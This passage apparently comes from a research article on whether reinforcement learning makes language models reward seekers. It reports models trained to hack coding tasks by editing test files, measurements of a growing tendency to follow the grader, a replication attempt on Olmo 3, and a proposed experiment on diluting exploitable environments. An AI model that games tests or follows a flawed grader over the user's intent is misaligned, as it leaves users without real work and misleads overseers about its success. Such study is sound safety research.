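Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack coding tasks by editing the test files. For comprehensions, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a model based on gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in one based on Kimi K2.5. The documents did not mention the exploits, so learning to hack seems to have strengthened a broader tendency to follow the grader, at least on short Python tasks. This fits with hacks spreading more readily between coding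 tasks than to other subjects.

These results cannot show whether the number or the share of exploitable environments matters, because the researchers compared stages of a single run and did not vary its environments. A later checkpoint had trained for longer, so it had probably had more exposure to flawed graders and more practice on sound ones. Either or both might explain the rise. The comparison also does not show whether a less varied run of the same length would have produced a smaller grader gap.

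### Reasons to doubt that dilution strengthens the habit

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried to repeat the measurement on Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Olmo 3's developers had published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The model's training may not have encouraged reward-seeking, or the method may have failed to detect it. Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result on a new model would be ambiguous, because they had to revise their documents and training recipe repeatedly to get reliable results.

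Even if variety favours a general motivation, it need not be a desire for reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motivations are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. A model could also learn to do each task as the user intended, which also earns reward across environments as long as most graders are sound. Clean environments reward this motivation and reward-seeking about equally, but exploitable ones favour reward-seeking. Adding sound graders would not remove that advantage, but replacing the flawed ones with sound ones would.

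Adding clean environments could therefore eliminate a particular exploit while leaving reward-seeking unchanged or making it stronger, but the evidence for this is mostly theoretical. *Physics of RL* proposes an experiment that would test it more directly. Researchers would first fine-tune a model to reason about reward in some of its rollouts, then train copies of it by reinforcement learning on different numbers of environments. If the theory is right, reward-seeking should take over from a lower starting rate when there are more environments. To test dilution, they would also need to keep the number of exploitable environments fixed and add only clean ones.
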